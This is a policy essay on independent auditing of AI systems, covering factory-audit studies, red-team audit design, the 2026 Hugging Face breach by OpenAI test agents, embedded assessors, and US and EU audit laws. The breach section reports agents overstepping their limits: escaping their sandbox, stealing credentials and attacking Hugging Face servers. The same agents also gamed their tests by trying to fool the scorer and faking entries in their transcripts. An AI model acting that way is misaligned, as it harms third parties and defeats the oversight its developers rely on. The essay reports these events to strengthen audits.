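Clothing and electronics brands pay audit firms to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on safety, wages and child labour. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

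*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large audit firm conducted them all between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes fixed differences between factories, such as their industry. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
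|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included somebody who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more auditing courses | About one more per audit |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 6% more |

The effect of payment is much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the factories had less choice. The brands nearly always decided which factories the firm audited and who paid, so a factory that paid for its own audit usually couldn't shop around for a lenient firm the way a plant in Gujarat could. If that explains the difference, letting the audited company choose its auditor corrupts audits more than letting it pay. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but the comparison suggests that a large customer could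 improve an AI audit by naming the auditor, even if the vendor pays.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. Nobody revisited the factories to count the real violations, so a shorter list could mean a lenient auditor or a safer factory. The researchers interviewed the audit firm and found no sign that it assigned auditors in a way that would bias the results, but they couldn't rule out hidden causes. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) nevertheless cites the findings on payment and returning auditors as support for the view that organisations shouldn't pay their own auditors and that auditors should rotate.

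The finding about returning auditors matters for AIUC-1 because one organisation runs every quarterly round. All the factory audits came from a single firm, so the 4% figure concerns returning individuals. AIUC could send different people each quarter fairly cheaply, though a newcomer needs time to understand a complicated agent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

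### What a scheme for AI could copy

| Change in Gujarat | Closest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The certifier, an insurer or a regulator draws an approved testing firm by lot |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Vendors pay a published fee into a fund, which pays the testers |
| Repeat measurements | A second firm reruns a fifth of the attacks on a saved copy of the agent |
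| Pay for accuracy | Testers earn a bonus for finding flaws that somebody planted |

A flat audit fee suits textile plants better than AI agents, because the plants resemble each other, while one AI product may have two tools and another 50. A fund that paid the same fee to test both products would underpay the testers of the larger one, and underpaid auditors in Gujarat skimped on their work. The fee could rise with the number of tools and products.

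Random assignment would be harder to enforce on AI vendors than on Gujarat's plants, which had to accept their assigned auditor because the regulator could shut them down. A vendor that dislikes its assigned tester can leave a voluntary scheme for one that lets it choose. AIUC would face this problem if it tried to reduce its own conflicts of interest by assigning auditors by lot. Random assignment therefore needs a law, or an insurer or large customers who insist on it.

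The comparison with red-teaming is weakest on repeat measurement. A second visit with the same equipment can confirm the concentration of dust in a chimney, within the limits of daily variation. A red team's result also depends on the team's skill and ideas, so a second team that succeeds more often doesn't prove that the first was lenient.

Rerunning the first team's attacks removes some of this doubt. Suppose the team reports that 2 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and a checker sends the same 1,000 attacks to the same version and counts 10 successes. If the agent's failure rate was the same in both runs, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the checker would have good grounds to ask how the first team counted.

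An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a dirty plant had to write down a false number, which the colleges could then contradict. A lenient red team can try 1,000 weak attacks and truthfully report that none worked, and any rerun of those attacks would confirm the report.

Planted flaws would deal with this better, because the number planted is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the person they supervise reports it. They regard repeat measurements as a good substitute for such changes in the case of pollution, which varies by itself. A fund could pay testers by the share of planted flaws they find, much as Gujarat paid auditors by accuracy. A bonus for every flaw found would be worse, since testers would pad their reports with trivial ones.

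Other parts of an AI audit are more like pollution readings because they involve questions with definite answers, such as whether the $200 cap on refunds works, whether a supervisor approved a change in March, and whether the agent ran version 4.2 on a given day. A second auditor could check a random fifth of these answers without any of the difficulties of red-teaming.

A certifier that set a pass mark could also use the simplest test in the study, which is to plot every vendor's reported failure rate and look for a cluster just on the passing side. If the pass mark were 1% and an unusual number of results fell between 0.75% and 1%, the certifier could start by rechecking the auditors who reported those results. But AIUC-1 has no pass mark, and vendors rarely publish their failure rates.

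### Recent proposals for AI audits

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, comes closest to the Gujarat design. It grades audits partly by who controls the auditor. Self-review gets the lowest grade. For the highest grade, someone other than the audited company must appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today fall below the highest grade because the audited company pays for them.

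The protocol also grades whether an AI auditor shares components, such as the underlying model, with the system it audits. In Gujarat it helped that auditors and colleges used identical methods, because any difference in their readings then pointed to the auditor. When two testers are searching for flaws, shared methods are a weakness because both testers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws escape both testers. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). A second firm that reruns old attacks should therefore spend some of its time on new ones, preferably with different tools.

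*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more cautious about changing who pays. It recommends that payment never depend on the result, that auditors publish their conflicts of interest, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It suggests publishing the terms of the audit where clients pay auditors directly. These measures are sensible and much easier to adopt than a central pool. But Gujarat already had qualification rules, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, and its auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. Rules like these need someone to recheck the auditors' work.

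Many AI audits have not yet reached the stage where it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor would be.

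## OpenAI's outside assessors after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's account with an outside one, much as they can with MORSECORP's security scores. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations longer access.

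### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. It had also switched off its hacking filters, as AISI later did when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the exercises seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of them (22%), and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, and collected Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets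 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July about activity on the company's own systems, and staff connected the two incidents the next day.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package store. It shut the store down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

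These facts come from OpenAI's own report. The company deserves some credit for publishing them, since the outside investigators had agreed not to assess its safeguards or response. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working to assist OpenAI's lawyers rather than to inform the public.

### Six days on the premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators read transcripts of the agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't take data directly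 from OpenAI's systems or run the research model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had locked away.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked this selection with a method other auditors could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message store, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15, but could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI later repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

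OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by one simple search for agents that had used the message store. They drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. That result puts the share of messages from agents they never saw at no more than about 4.7%, with 95% confidence.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to mislead the investigators with the first selection. But although the company cooperated, that selection covered less than a third of the relevant activity, and the investigators would have had to rely on it if they had stopped after the planned two days. They learned only on the third visit that some of the transcripts contained faked entries.

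Six days was also short by METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, and said these could take weeks or months. Only OpenAI has published findings on those points for July's breach.

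### Where the two accounts differ

The outside assessors confirmed the main points of the story and reported its scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. This fits OpenAI's statement that the research model was mainly responsible. Both reports put much of the blame on impossible exercises, and both found many attempts to fool automated checks but little sign that agents tried to hide from people.

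OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it. Of the 100 agents they looked at that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. Software sorted these motives, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. The difference matters because stealing an answer spoils one test result, while a model that learns to fool the scorer could spoil all of them.

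OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who found faked tool calls in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). In the most advanced cases, the transcript showed one command while the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, and they saw no agent successfully erase an earlier entry.

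Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one it gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their agreed scope, so the question remains open. The question also matters for ordinary business agents, because AIUC-1's auditors rely on logs that needn't be tamper-evident.

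No outsider tested OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. In OpenAI's own experiments, the usual customer settings reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. The investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

Wijk and colleagues' own analysis also had a weakness. They had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to spell out that an action was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that Sol lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Checking a random sample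 of the work with another developer's model would have helped, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's model read the transcripts.

### Redactions, money and future invitations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn, without seeing the removed information, whether the investigators consider it important.

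METR took no payment for the work, as is its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. That sum would pay for 2,000 hours of an expert attacker's time at the $200 an hour assumed earlier.

The investigators refused a fee but were still under some pressure. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Unlike the auditor in Gujarat, who stood to lose next year's fee, METR stood to lose next year's access. Paying investigators from a central fund wouldn't remove that worry, but a legal right of entry would. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB,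 the agency that investigates American air crashes.

### The agreements of November 2026

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI on 16 November named four "embedded" assessors, who would work inside the company. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the other accounts discussed below.

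| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Whether models behave as intended, and how well OpenAI monitors them, with a focus on its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Access as agreed with OpenAI, narrower scope than METR had proposed |
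| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, public findings |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some public findings |

OpenAI offered the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each needs. These include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo's first stage covers public models and selected unreleased ones, and OpenAI supplies the computing power for Apollo's own tests.

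Apollo's assignment is the clearest because it consists of four claims to check, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. A single example would refute the third claim, but Apollo can confirm it only by seeing nearly all of the internal use, so it would need a check like the one with 100 random messages. The fourth is even harder to confirm because undetected reasoning leaves no example to study.

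Each claim also depends on what counts as subversion. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. An agent can escape control by openly breaking a rule, without any secret plan, so OpenAI could lose on that allegation in court and still pass Apollo's test.

### What OpenAI still decides

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics said the November terms fell well short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's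 parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but Apollo's own announcement supports much of the criticism.

If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who wanted to know why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June would probably need to read that day's messages and talk to the people who wrote them.

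OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The first point is true, and some limits are reasonable in a pilot. But the approval rule deters the employees an assessor most needs to hear from, because someone with something awkward to report may not want the company to know who reported it.

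Apollo has more freedom over what it publishes. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a reported refusal still gives readers a signal, though a vague one if they don't know what the employee said.

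The announced protocols also cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR's policy rules out payment for independent assessments. Goodfire's position is more awkward, regardless of who pays, because it is helping OpenAI debug the training runs it studies. A buyer should therefore treat Goodfire's findings more like a consultant's than an auditor's.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives outside assessment three purposes: validating safety claims, guarding against blind spots and increasing transparency. Goodfire mainly helps guard against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, which large developers fund, likewise treats outside testing mainly as a source of useful signals for the developer. Regulators care most about validation and transparency, and OpenAI's power to approve its assessors matters for those two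 purposes.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded outside evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them whether or not other companies followed. On 12 September, Altman promised to match that commitment. OpenAI's agreements show how much such a broad promise can narrow once lawyers and security staff write the terms. The same questions apply to Anthropic's programme: whether evaluators can read internal messages, whether employees can approach them privately, and who makes the final decision on redactions.

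An obvious first task for an evaluator inside Anthropic would be to estimate how much of the company's model development AI does. NPR described concern in the field about a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up that development significantly. Outsiders can't judge AI's share of the work from a company's summary, but someone with access to the code, the approvals and the people who wrote them could make a fair estimate.

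### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, offers a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such arrangements. At AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. Over the next two levels, they gain time and access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they verify claims continuously, using methods that should hold up against deception. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside checking based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and concludes that even the best current AI assessments lack features standard in older industries.

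The METR and Redwood investigation fits best at AAL-1, the bottom of the scale. It lasted six days, covered one incident and depended on data that OpenAI retrieved, although its check for missing transcripts was better than AAL-1 requires. Transluce's pilot also belongs near AAL-1 because it is a six-week review of one set of tests, with access approved in advance.

Apollo's assessment probably comes closer to AAL-2, since it lasts four months, includes unreleased models and allows independent experiments. It shouldn't rank much higher, because Apollo is looking for deception by the models, and an audit at the top of the scale would also have to withstand deception by the company. An assessor can't rule that out when the company selects the evidence and witnesses, even if the company is honest.

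METR's place on the AAL scale depends on the access it gets, and Goodfire's work isn't really an audit. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are repeated reliably, but each is a short attack on a finished product. Without deep access to the vendor's systems, these tests fall below the lowest level of the scale, and even with the annual audit of controls they would hardly rise above AAL-1.

### Working inside the company or testing every quarter

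Six people working for four months is 24 person-months of labor, not counting computing. A developer the size of OpenAI can afford that, but the vendor of the hypothetical refund agent can't. A quarterly test costs less partly because testers can reuse their methods on many vendors, while each embedded team has to learn how one company works.

Embedded assessors and quarterly product tests also cover different things. No quarterly test of a commercial product would have found the July breach, because the agents responsible ran inside OpenAI's laboratory and most used a model that nobody could buy. An embedded assessor who could read security alerts might have questioned the decision of 27 June. But a shop can't learn from Apollo's findings about OpenAI's models whether its own refund cap works. Apollo's reports also wouldn't replace the developers' own misuse tests that AIUC-1 accepts, because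 Apollo is studying a different danger.

After AISI got past GPT-5.5's guardrails, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the repair. Unlike the November agreements, a fixed quarterly schedule would at least have given the testers another chance within three months.

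Using outside testers doesn't necessarily make red-teaming safer. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests. An outside firm that attacks powerful agents with their safeguards off needs containment at least as good as the developer's, and OpenAI's own containment was inadequate in July.

The public has so far learned much more from the deeper investigations than from quarterly tests. Wijk and colleagues published 91 pages and OpenAI 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). UiPath's announcement of its quarterly tests gave no failure rate. The difference has little to do with where the testers work, since AIUC could publish its results too. OpenAI could also adopt the quarterly schedule. After the pilots end, it could let one assessor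 return every three months, draw its own random sample of transcripts from the full archive, and publish how many it requested and how many it received.

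## The White House Accord and the laws of Illinois, California and the EU

OpenAI tied its November agreements with outside assessors to a promise it had made at the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Accord is voluntary, but Illinois, California and the European Union have passed laws on the same subject, which vary widely in how much outside checking they require.

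### The four layers

The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". First, the company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, particularly around hacking and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

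Banks and public companies have used this structure for decades, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. But a bank also has a government supervisor that can read its audits and punish it. The Accord gives no federal agency that job and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could probably treat that as deception, but a company that never hired an auditor would be much harder to pursue.

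### What the signatories left open

The signatories did not define independence, set qualifications for auditors, specify test methods or require publication of results. They also set no interval between audits, so two assessments ten years apart would arguably satisfy the wording.

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose one developer designs a filter to block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and another designs one to block 60%. If both filters perform to specification, both developers get a clean report. SOC 2 has the same weakness to some extent, but its auditors at least start from published criteria.

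Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments that differ greatly in rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the gap she describes is plain from the text. She also argues that evaluators deserve scrutiny when they helped to design the controls they review. This concern applies to AIUC's gap assessments, although Desai praises the joint AICPA and AIUC scheme in the same article.

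CNA (2026) reported that administration officials and the six companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance with the Accord.

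The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. This may not matter if the auditors spend January learning how the companies work, but the committees will have little outside evidence at their first meetings. The standards also concern the companies' controls, so they won't determine who is fit to be an auditor.

According to the White House statement, the auditor monitors "model safety", but under the Accord itself, the auditor assesses controls. As in the suit against Target's assessor, these are different jobs, and a company that wants only the cheaper assessment of controls can cite the Accord.

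### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to go beyond disclosure and require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York, which rely on developers' reports about themselves.

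The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The imaginary refund vendor is far too small to qualify. The law is also about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, so the auditor would have no reason to examine a refund agent even if OpenAI sold it.

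From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The yearly audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework, which also covers:

- reports that the developer publishes with each new model
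- summaries, normally every three months, that it sends to the state about risks from using its models internally
- a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk

The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit needn't touch them.

The summaries share AIUC-1's quarterly schedule but not its method, because the developer writes them. However, they cover models that are not for sale, such as the one that did most of the hacking in July.

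As with ISO/IEC 42001, the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't set those thresholds, so a developer with lax ones could pass the audit. However, the framework is public, so critics can compare companies' thresholds, and failing to follow it is a violation.

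### The Illinois auditor's independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier-model safety. No state body approves auditors, and the developer still chooses and pays its own, the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. The Act also doesn't bar auditors who advised on the framework, though the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest.

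The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The Act mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to test a model or interview the staff on duty during an incident would have to negotiate permission.

Employees who work on safety incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to state or federal officials, and the developer can't punish them for it or forbid it by contract. The list of people they may report to doesn't include the auditor, which is strange because an auditor on the premises may be the easiest person for a worried employee to approach.

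### What the public sees, and the fines

The auditor's report states whether the developer substantially complied and describes material deviations, the internal controls, the method and the information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. UiPath and Intercom disclosed much less about their AIUC-1 audits.

The developer decides what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and national security, and has to describe and justify the redactions. The state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted version too. Unlike the outside investigators of the July breach, Illinois auditors have no right to tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important. Adding one sentence to the Act would give them that right.

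A developer that skips the audit, publishes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company at the $500 million threshold, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take about 4,000 hours, which would cost $800,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. The maximum fine for skipping a first audit is therefore only $200,000 more than the cost of a thorough one. Most developers would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

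Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that Illinois, New York and California have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all three states. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule, if Illinois has designated that rule and it requires equivalent independent audits. The Accord imposes no requirements, so it wouldn't qualify. But the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law, and if a federal law required weaker audits than Illinois does, people would dispute what counts as equivalent.

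### California: approving the checkers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills about the organisations that check AI systems. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps for selecting and regulating them. It must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation will report annually, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

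AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry is the closest thing to accreditation in American AI law, and unlike AIUC, the state does not sell certificates.

California's scheme is voluntary for developers, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. A company does not have to hire any organisation on the state's list. Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors. A developer could choose its Illinois auditor from California's registry, and Illinois could later require this.

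### The EU: most high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers far more companies than the American laws because it regulates particular uses of AI. Its "high-risk" uses include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams and controlling border crossings, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Ordinary customer service isn't on the list, so the shop's refund agent wouldn't need a conformity assessment in Europe either.

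For most listed uses, the provider assesses itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, uses the technical documentation to check that the software does too, and confirms that it designed and monitors the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to review any of this before the first customer uses the software, though authorities can demand the documents later.

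This is a first-party declaration in ISO's sense. It is stricter than a trust page because the provider must produce the documentation and faces a fine if it is wrong. But a company can score itself against a detailed list and still be badly mistaken, as the MORSECORP case showed.

A notified body is an organisation that an EU government has approved to assess products. The AI Act requires one in two situations. Some products, such as many medical devices, already needed one under older safety laws, and the assessment now includes the AI. Systems for biometric uses, such as recognising faces at a distance, also need one unless the provider has fully applied official European standards, in which case it may assess itself. (When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

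For biometric systems, the notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, can run its own tests if the provider's evidence isn't convincing, and audits the provider periodically. Its certificate lasts at most four years. Both routes require a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is closer to AIUC's advice to the FSB on material changes than to a fixed quarterly schedule.

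According to the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because they thought professional certifiers had too little experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses without a new law.

These duties haven't begun. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Pentagon also suspended its outside assessments of contractors in July 2026, so buyers shouldn't rely on an audit requirement before it takes effect. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

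### The EU's code of practice

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by red-teaming. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. It doesn't specify who does the red-teaming and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

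With two exceptions, developers that follow the code's safety chapter bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. The evaluators look at four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating expensive tests on minor versions, but the developer itself makes the comparison. OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite order, which shows that such comparisons can be wrong even when everyone is honest.

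The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this was probably necessary because few qualified evaluators are available. But a developer could offer poor access or a tight schedule, attract no evaluators and go ahead without them. The Commission could make this less likely by asking to see the terms offered.

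Meta, which signed the Accord, refused in 2025 to sign the code. It must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Whether outside evaluators are ready

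David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, puts the responsibility for safety on developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that people exaggerate the danger and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, a White House official told Curi (2026) that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that the companies have the most expertise and can slow down their own models if they are worried.

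Other critics object to the evaluators. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading companies, and that some evaluators face criticism for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a grave danger. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

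The conflict is worth disclosing, but it is a poor argument for letting companies police themselves, since a company's own staff are closer to it than any outside evaluator. It is a better argument for a register like California's, with conflict-of-interest rules that apply to every evaluator, whatever their opinions. The Accord lets each company pick its evaluator, which does nothing to prevent close ties between them.

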